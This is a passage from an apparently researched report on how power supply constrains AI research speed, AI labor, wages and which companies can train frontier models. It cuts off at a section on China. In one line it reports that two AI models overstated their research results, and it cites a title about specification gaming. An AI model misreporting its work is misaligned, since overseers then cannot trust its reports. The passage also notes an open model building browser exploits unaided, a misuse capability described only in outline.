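With ten times the labor, the speeds in the top and bottom rows differ by less than a factor of two. So we can infer little from modest AI speed-ups about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. The table also doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, which would reduce all these speeds over time. But the ceiling is proportional to compute, so under a power limit it would still grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year as more efficient chips replaced old ones.

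Epoch AI has used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon slow down. It cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, which would limit AI research to less than six times its current speed.

### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automation could multiply research labor by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

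Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful. A factory can take years to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. They could work mainly on improvements that need the least compute, such as better data or better tools for existing models.

His most important reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability on the same chips. Better software therefore increases both inputs and raises the ceiling.

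More efficient algorithms don't help if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because those runs use the same algorithms. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments developers could run has fallen over the past decade. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which is good evidence that near-frontier experiments weren't the main limit in the past. But small experiments may become less informative as the gap between them and the largest runs widens.

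Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He thinks unlimited researchers, no matter how capable, would probably speed up today's progress at least tenfold. But this judgment comes from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, so a skeptic could still accept a low ceiling.

He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. He puts the chance of at least five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. Even within his range, the elasticity matters fairly early. With 1,000 times the labor, research is 10 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if it is 1.

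Another objection is that the formula gives implausible results from some starting points. If an AI company had all of today's chips but only one slow-thinking employee, an elasticity of 0.7 would imply that adding billions of brilliant researchers would make it only about six times as fast. Yet real companies with the same chips and a few thousand ordinary researchers surely get much more than six times as much done as that company would. The ceiling therefore makes sense only if companies today have labor and compute roughly in balance.

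Davidson defends that assumption on the grounds that companies pay top researchers enormous salaries while the researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input is close to useless. The history is harder to explain, because compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and research labor by three or four. If the two were strong complements, extra compute should be almost worthless by now. Davidson accepts this as an argument against the simple formula. The argument is weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, which have not become more plentiful.

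### What companies' past choices show

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from how AI companies divide their research budgets. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on compute, the two inputs are probably substitutes, and if they spent a smaller share, the inputs are probably complements.

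Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. The slope of that relationship is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. They estimated it at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Each such experiment had become more expensive even though compute had become cheaper, because training runs had grown so fast. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

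The choice between these versions determines whether an explosion on fixed hardware is plausible. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules it out unless discoveries make later discoveries so much easier that human researchers alone could have set one off. They think discoveries are unlikely to help that much.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate can reflect only changes in staff numbers, which include people who don't do research. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That is just within the range for complements, and would put the ceiling at around 300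 times today's speed.

Both later contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes their own estimates as inconclusive.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Even if researchers can find better algorithms without more compute, they may need large amounts of compute to benefit from them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They reversed individual improvements in small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

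Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes that save more compute as models grow. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, older neural networks that process text one piece at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the easier of two performance targets, and 29 times as much to reach the harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, and got a factor of 352.

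A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more training data multiplied the gain by 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any size multiplied it by another 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on size account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over the same period could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.3 times a year.

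Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including those caused by energy constraints, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. In their reconstruction, someone who already had 2023's compute in 2012 would have gained the full factor of 3,360 by changing algorithms. Similarly, a leading company whose compute stopped growing for lack of power could still get more than the small-scale gains, because it could use new algorithms on very large training runs. But it would lose the additional compute savings that existing algorithms deliver as runs get bigger.

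Cunningham and colleagues' appendix gives a simple formula for an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a level set by training compute. Once a company reaches that level, further discoveries don't help until it has more compute. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit, but the example shows why past algorithmic progress can't simply be projected onto a company with fixed compute.

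The more serious difficulty for such a company is finding the next algorithm as important as the transformer architecture. An algorithm that saves hundreds of times as much compute at full size may look unremarkable in a small test, or even worse than the existing method, so researchers who rely on small experiments could discard it. This weakens Davidson's suggestion that companies could learn what they need from ever smaller experiments.

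The evidence has two large gaps. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude of compute. Their study also covers innovations only up to 2023. Since then, much of the progress has come from training models to reason at length and from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning alone was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, although it makes models more expensive to run. It is still unclear whether these newer gains also depend on scale.

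### Limits that more power would not remove

Some research is slow because one step has to wait for another. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could finish in ten minutes, because they would have to design changes, install them, test them and start again.

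AI research has the same problem. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes time, and the next one often depends on its result. Many AI researchers working at once also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell calls the methods that make this possible "parallelization technology" and argues that standard models of automated research leave it out.

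If these methods improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, they don't hold research back. If they improve more slowly, an explosion could still happen but would take longer. If they improve slowly enough, automation would speed up progress but not make it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't estimate which outcome is most likely. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs immediately, but copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots.

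If research is slow because experiments have to follow one another, faster chips would help more than additional ones, and a company with plenty of electricity would face much the same problem as one short of power. Both would progress more slowly than Davidson expects, and the difference between them would be smaller than the production function suggests.

### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that judgment can replace compute. It tested how well AIs design experiments and interpret the results, which is one part of research taste. Each of the eight tasks was an open-ended problem in AI development, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. The AI being tested proposed experiments, and a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported back. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for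 up to 40 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. An AI that matched an expert's final score with half the compute counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A company that could achieve this across all its research would gain as much as it would from about two and a half years of improvements in chip efficiency.

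Among leading models, this ability has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, the model's estimate of the chance that improving taste alone would make research keep accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because experiments at leading companies are far larger than theirs and many run at once.

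The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. AI now reaches a good result with less compute, but its advantage over experts shrinks when the goal is the best result possible in the full 40 hours. The tasks also came with a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop.

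None of the 540 AI submissions examined contained a component new to the research literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. However, the human experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may have been too short or too small to reward invention.

Extra thinking seemed to save some compute. Jaffe and Sherburn had one version of Opus 5.0 keep working on its plans while experiments ran, instead of waiting for the results. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no improvement. Its runs also cost 53 percent more.

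A company with limited power would also have to count the power used for that thinking. TasteVal's 40-hour limit covers only the experiments. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, and at $2.50 an hour the experiments made up at most $100 of that. The AI agents therefore cost more than the experiments whose compute they were saving. Thinking should be a smaller share of the total in larger experiments, since a test on 1,000 chips doesn't need 1,000 times as much thought as a test on one.

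### Where AI researchers still fall short

AI models have done less well on tests that require a new idea. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI gave two models a research problem. Human researchers had recently found a new training method for it, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method.

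In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the Princeton group behind the project asked the researchers who did the original work to grade the agents' papers. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. Two questions are a small sample, although a second model showed the same weaknesses.

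There are signs of improvement. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes to an existing solution, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced some new ideas. AI companies are also acting as though AI labor is worth running fewer experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may have started very small, but the company could have used those chips for experiments instead.

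These results are consistent if AI is already good at improving known methods with little compute but still poor at finding new ones. In that case, a company whose power supply had stopped growing could expect steady improvements from AI for a while, and the ten-year delay looks too pessimistic because it assumes no benefit from better-chosen experiments. The two-and-a-half-year delay would require AI to keep finding improvements after the known methods had run out, perhaps including some that show their value only in very large training runs, and nobody has shown that AI can do this.

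### An experiment with restricted compute

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that new experiments would do more to settle this question than further analysis of weak data. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies assign random amounts of research labor and compute for experiments to different teams. That would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labor instead.

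The most informative version would give a team far less compute than usual and far more labor. Suppose it had a tenth of the normal experiment compute, somewhat worse than the projected shortfall after three and a half years of frozen power. Suppose it also had 1,000 times the normal labor, supplied by AI. With equal weights, the production function makes very different predictions about how fast the team would work:

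| Elasticity | Speed compared with a normal team |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 times |
| 0.83 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |

The company would have to try the resulting algorithms in a large training run, because small tests could miss improvements that depend on scale or favor ones that fade at larger scale. It would also need a second team with the same extra labor but normal compute. If both teams made disappointing progress, the cause might be the difficulty of coordinating so many AI researchers rather than a lack of experiments. Trammell suggests measuring that difficulty separately, by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

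A company unwilling to spend that much could ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Cunningham and colleagues list this as the cheapest option. The answers would show whether managers currently need staff or compute more, but managers would be guessing about a workforce 1,000 times as large, where the predictions differ most.

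## How much work AI could do on a fixed supply of power

Electricity also limits how much work companies can get from an already trained model. On one view, a power shortage would restrict the use of AI more than its development. The largest training run of 2030 might need 4 to 6 GW, while running enough copies of a model to do a large part of the world's work could take hundreds of GW.

### AI workers per gigawatt

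Three quantities determine how many AI workers can run at once:

AI workers = inference power (joules per second) × tokens per joule ÷ tokens per second per worker

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An AI worker here means enough computing to do a person's work at a person's speed, on tasks AI can already do.

Suppose a site uses 1 GW of facility power entirely for inference. With the same chips and ratio of compute to power as Stargate's Abilene site, it would hold about 950,000 H100-equivalents, or 380,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that all 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second if they ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, with inputs of 8,000 tokens. Output would fall to 6 billion tokens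 per second with inputs of 25,000 tokens and 500 million with inputs of 128,000.

The 1 GW site would have a ninth of those chips, so it could generate about 2.2 billion, 670 million or 56 million tokens per second. That is 2.2, 0.67 or 0.06 tokens per joule. Long inputs reduce output so much because the chips have to process the whole input before generating the first token, then read a stored version of it from memory for every new token.

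The number of tokens needed to do one worker's job is harder to estimate. Epoch AI used two methods in October 2025. The first converts the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, into roughly 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, or 8 per second. The second uses GPT-5's token use on software tasks that take a person an hour, which ranged from 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 28 to 280 per second of the person's time. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, assumes 57.6 million tokens per 160-hour month, or 100 per second.

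The table shows how many AI workers could run at once on 1 GW.

| Tokens per second per worker | 8,000-token inputs | 25,000-token inputs | 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (human thinking speed) | 270 million | 80 million | 7 million |
| 28 | 80 million | 24 million | 2 million |
| 100 | 22 million | 7 million | 600,000 |
| 280 | 8 million | 2.4 million | 200,000 |

The number of AI workers that 1 GW can support varies by a factor of 40 with input length and by a factor of 34 with tokens per worker. Short inputs are a poor guide to current use, because AI agents doing long tasks in many steps now dominate inference traffic. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports this finding. Assuming that AI workers process tokens at the speed of human thought also makes the estimate too high, at least for software, where models get through far more text than a person would. At 100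 tokens per second per worker and with the two longer inputs, 1 GW supports about 0.6 to 7 million AI workers.

Epoch's estimate for OpenAI falls within that range. Epoch put the company's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is equivalent to 80 million workers if tokens are converted at human thinking speed, or 2.4 to 24 million at the rate GPT-5 uses tokens on software tasks. Combining the methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers have eight-hour days, so about 2.3 million would be running at any moment. OpenAI's inference chips probably needed around 0.7 GW, so each gigawatt would run about 3 million workers at once. An older method, which divides a company's compute by an estimate of the human brain's, would have given only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI.

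How much work AI could do also depends on the model. Li and Bye (2026) calculated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's best models, or 1.9 billion with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AI has perhaps 40 to 60 GW of power worldwide. If half of that went to inference, it could run between about 10 million and 200 million AI workers, probably nearer the low end because older chips are much less efficient at this work. 01.me's total for early 2026 was 6.8 million workers. One of its methods divides what customers pay AI companies by the price of a worker, so it measures work sold and leaves out idle capacity.

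An AI worker that runs around the clock works as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks. Matching the hours of America's 100 million knowledge workers would take 24 million AI workers and 4 to 43 GW. Matching the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take 120 to 1,500 GW, and the upper figure is three times the average output of all US power plants. On these numbers, power would limit AI's use throughout the economy long before it prevented a company from training a leading model. But these figures are based only on hours, and today's AI can't do most of those jobs no matter how many copies run.

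### Agent capacity is growing faster than compute

Chips have recently improved more at running agents than at raw arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November 2026, Li found that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while its compute grew 2.6-fold. Li measured this capacity with an index of chip performance introduced the same month in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index includes memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second.

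Memory speed matters because a model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips fetch the model's parameters and the stored input from memory, and their arithmetic units sit idle for much of that time. A chip with faster memory can therefore generate more text even if its peak number of operations per second is no higher.

Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of compute. Operations per joule grow about 1.4-fold a year, so agent work per watt grew roughly 2.5-fold. This is an inference from two separate trends, but it suggests that a company with a fixed power supply could expand its AI workforce much faster than its compute. Even so, if it replaced a fifth of its chips with ones 2.5 times as good, it would get only 30 percent more work in the first year.

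AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, shows a bigger jump between particular chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt for Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, and 2,600 for the older H200. Forkast reports 91,507 for the GB300 when the required speed is only 20 tokens per second. These results seem to leave out much of a data center's power, since they imply less than a kilowatt per chip. A whole site would run about a third as many agents per megawatt, or around 22 million per gigawatt based on the 61,400 figure. The comparison between chips also favors new hardware, because an older chip must serve far fewer agents at once to meet the required speed.

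Gains this large may not last. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its total compute 3.4-fold, and expected the slower of the two to limit growth eventually. Once memory stops being the limit, agent work can grow only as fast as compute, unless models come to need less compute to run.

### Customers, experiments or training

OpenAI is the only leading developer with much public data on how it uses its compute, so it is the easiest case from which to judge how a company would divide a fixed power supply. In 2024 it spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, according to Epoch AI, so inference got 31 percent of the total. Epoch put inference's share at 44 percent by autumn 2025. OpenAI's early plan for 2026 suggests a shift back toward training, because the $32 billion planned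 for training would be 64 percent of the $50 billion that Brockman expected the company to spend on computing.

These figures come from different documents and may not cover the same costs. Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models from its own data centers, using compute equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet by Epoch AI's high estimate. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that OpenAI funds research only with what is left after serving customers.

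Anthropic and OpenAI cut back some services when compute ran short in 2026. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Anthropic counted subscribers' sessions more heavily against their usage limits during peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while its coding assistant reached four million weekly developers. Both companies seem to have cut the uses that earned the least per unit of compute.

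If the power shortage got worse, companies would probably cut back on large experiments next, because these are easier to postpone than work for paying customers or the training run for the next product. How much they cut would depend on their rivals. A company could cut research fairly safely if its competitors faced the same power limit, but not if one of them had secured another 2 GW.

AI researchers would run on the same chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company short of experiment compute should run no AI researchers at all until their ideas are better than those of its best people. That seems too strict, because AI also writes code and analyzes results, and a large AI research staff needs little power at first. By the estimate above, 100 MW would support 60,000 to 700,000 AI workers, while the leading AI companies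 together employ on the order of 10,000 people. The power needed may not stay small, since OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Wages when computing is scarce

Scarce computing would also affect what people earn. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo considers an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. In the long run, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing needed to do the same job, since no employer would pay more. Scarcer computing raises that value and keeps people competitive in more kinds of work.

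Epoch estimates that an hour of debugging by GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 in 2025, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. AI work would have to become 5 to 100 times as expensive before the engineer was cheaper. Electricity prices alone could not raise the cost that much. At 0.6 to 7 million AI workers per gigawatt, each one draws between about 150 watts and 1.8 kilowatts, which costs less than 20 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Competition for the limited number of chips that have power could cause an increase that large.

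Even without a power ceiling, it is uncertain whether demand for computing will outgrow supply. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, and it thought a computing shortage was probably near. But Li and Bye's figures suggest that a glut is also possible. If a fifth of the chips made through 2027 served paying customers at today's prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but at their recent growth rate they would earn only about $1 trillion. Prices would have to fall unless demand grew faster. A power ceiling would make a glut less likely, because supply could then grow only as chips improved.

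A power shortage would protect some human workers more than others, because companies would use scarce chips where AI saves the most labor per unit of computing. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so a shortage would do little to protect translators. It would help people whose work requires an AI to keep a lot of material in its context, such as engineers who maintain a large program.

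### Economic growth and weak links

In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes over all the work that growth depends on. Output then grows in proportion to computing, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. If the power supply were fixed, computing would still grow by 40 percent a year as long as chips kept improving, so in principle such an economy could grow by up to the same rate. When chips stopped improving, growth from this source would end and human labor would keep some of its scarcity value.

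Today's economy is far from that point because AI can't do many essential tasks. Economists such as Charles Jones call these tasks weak links, because output depends heavily on the tasks that improve least. Suppose AI could do unlimited work on tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output could then rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its earlier level. Automating a fifth of the economy would raise output by at most 25 percent, and automating half would at most double it.

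A power ceiling would therefore slow growth only slightly while AI can do only a minority of tasks, because the tasks left to people would soon limit what extra AI workers could add. It would slow growth much more once AI could do nearly everything. *GATE* models both stages. In that model, training determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing left for inference determines how much of that work gets done. Holding computing fixed would slow growth by limiting both the range of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does.

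### Would cheaper AI work use more electricity?

When chips or models become more efficient, AI work gets cheaper and customers buy more of it. If the price halves and purchases more than double, total power use rises. Recent history fits this pattern. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, yet AI's power use has roughly doubled every year. This doesn't prove that lower prices caused the increase, because models also became able to do things that nobody could buy before.

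If all the available power is already in use and supply can't grow, greater efficiency would let companies do more work with the power they have. It would also increase demand for power, but total use couldn't rise, so companies would be willing to pay more for the next gigawatt.

### Dangerous capabilities may need few copies

A single AI worker may be enough for a dangerous act, even though large-scale economic change needs many millions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a test in which Epoch researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model developed attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers ran the test offline and couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

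At $2.50 an hour, $1,000 rents an H100 for 400 hours. The chip and its share of the data center draw nearly 2 kilowatts, so each attack used no more than about 800 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a month. No plausible shortage would keep an attacker from getting that much electricity. A power ceiling could still delay the training of a more dangerous model, but it would do little to prevent misuse once the model was trained.

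Some dangers depend on how many AIs can run at once. A software intelligence explosion would need a large AI workforce, and so might a campaign to defraud millions of people individually. A limited power supply could slow both. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of agents are dramatically more capable than a few. If he is right, limiting the number of agents would reduce the amount of harm they could do more than its severity.

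The first models with a new ability may also need much more computing to run than later ones, which would favor companies with plenty of electricity. But even if an attack like the one on Firefox took a thousand times as much computing, a 1 GW site could supply the electricity for it in 48 minutes.

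## Which companies and countries could still build frontier models

Misusing a trained model takes little electricity, but training a frontier model (one that competes with the best) takes a great deal. A power shortage could therefore reduce the number of companies able to build frontier models, and it might also change which countries they work in.

### Why scarce power favors companies that already have it

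While the power supply grows quickly, a newcomer can compete for new capacity. AI's total power capacity has roughly doubled every year, so about half of the capacity at the end of each year is new. If growth slowed to 50% a year, a third would be new. If growth stopped, a newcomer could get only the capacity that current users were leaving. If ten-year leases expired evenly over time, a tenth of all capacity would come up for renewal each year, and the existing tenants could bid for that too.

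Some leases are even longer. According to Hutcheson, the first lease at Lake Mariner, a New York State site that serves Anthropic, runs for ten years, and the tenant can extend it twice, by five years each time. A newcomer might have to wait two decades for that site.

The cost of entry is also high. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Anthropic's recent deals come close to that, at up to $45 billion of debt per gigawatt. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for just over 1 GW of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and $15.2 billion for data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Utilities may also want a deposit before they build a connection, and some laws make data centers bring their own power supply.

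Established companies can borrow this money more cheaply. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of that debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5 percent. Part of the gap exists because the protected lenders are also repaid first. But a newcomer that had to pay 8.5 percent on all $30 billion could owe about $800 million more in interest each year.

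### Who owns the largest sites and who uses them

The companies that train the leading models often don't own the data centers they use. The table combines the latest capacity estimates with Epoch AI's June 2026 list of owners and users. Figures marked "projected" are Epoch's June forecasts for later in the year.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1.5 million |
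| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.0 million |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 1.0 million (projected) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 820,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 740,000 (projected) |
| Madison, Mississippi | Amazon | Anthropic | 510,000 (projected) |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 280,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own none of these sites. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, and that the price may include a large premium. Google also competes with Anthropic while supplying it with chips and guaranteeing part of its data center rent.

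A developer short of power can therefore rent chips from a rival that has more than it needs. But the rival can charge a high price or refuse to renew the lease once it wants the chips for its own models.

AI compute is concentrated, but less than the size of these sites suggests. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The AI labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15 percent. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and uses such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

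OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Outside forecasters expected each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, for a combined 17 to 30 percent of the world's 40 to 60 GW. So there is still enough computing outside the top five companies for other frontier developers, but a developer would have to gather it from many owners and outbid its current users.

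### Is power the main barrier?

Having the most electricity and compute doesn't guarantee having the best models. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta owned more than OpenAI rented. Yet in May 2026 Epoch judged that Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding agents, and that Meta was still trying to catch up. This is partly because both companies use many of their chips for other things. Talent is probably another reason, since Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages to close the gap.

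Chips are scarce as well. The price of renting a GPU, the most common kind of AI chip, rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. A shortage of either power or chips would raise rental prices, so the increase doesn't show which was the limit. But Epoch AI also reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory in its 2027 flagship chip because memory is expensive and in short supply, and more electricity wouldn't ease that shortage.

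The evidence on finance changed during 2026. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, yet it found lenders for nearly the whole amount, so Hutcheson didn't expect finance to stop frontier companies soon. For these deals, developers supplied land with a large power connection, permits and finished grid studies, which was harder to replace than financing. Three of the developers, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, had acquired their sites as bitcoin miners.

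In the autumn, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, fell by about 40 percent in a month, even though the companies had no spare chips to offer (Sirois, 2026, *How These Growth Stories Became Cautionary Debt Tales*). CoreWeave had $41.6 billion of corporate debt and customers who wanted more computing than it could deliver (Sirois, 2026, *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains*). Worries about that debt also pulled down Oracle's shares, according to Deutscher (2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*).

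A falling share price doesn't prove that a company can't borrow, and Edwards (2026), in *CoreWeave investor explains*, presents a shareholder who thinks the critics are wrong. Still, these companies had customers and chips, but investors worried about how they would pay for growth. Even the largest technology companies have less room to fund growth from their own cash than before. In June, Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

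Hutcheson's conclusion therefore holds best for developers with fast-growing revenue and a rich supplier willing to guarantee their debts. For almost everyone else, finance looks like at least as high a barrier as power. Each barrier also makes the other harder to overcome, because lenders want evidence of a power connection and utilities want customers who can pay. A company with only a power connection can do well by renting out its sites, as bitcoin miners have, but this doesn't bring it closer to training a frontier model.

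### What fewer frontier developers would mean for safety

Having fewer frontier developers would make some safety measures easier. A government could put inspectors in five companies more easily than in fifty. It would also be easier for five companies to agree on a safety test or a pause, and for each to check whether the others were complying. A reckless newcomer would find it hard to get enough computing power to catch up.

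But each remaining company would have more power. If one of them controlled a large share of the world's AI workers, its executives could gain economic and political influence that voters and courts would struggle to check. A mistake in one company's training methods would affect more of the AI in use, and there would be fewer independent systems to compare that company's AI against. Governments that depended on two or three suppliers might also hesitate to punish them.

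A smaller field also would not necessarily race less. Two companies that are nearly level may take more risks than ten spread far apart, because each knows that a few months would decide who leads. How much electricity scarcity helps safety therefore depends on whether governments use the chance to oversee a small group of companies. If they don't, scarcity would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead.

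Leasing complicates oversight because it divides control. A regulator overseeing Colossus 2 would have to deal with an owner and three users, two of which train competing frontier models. But a landlord could also help enforce safety rules by refusing to supply a tenant that ignored them.

### China has the electricity but not the chips

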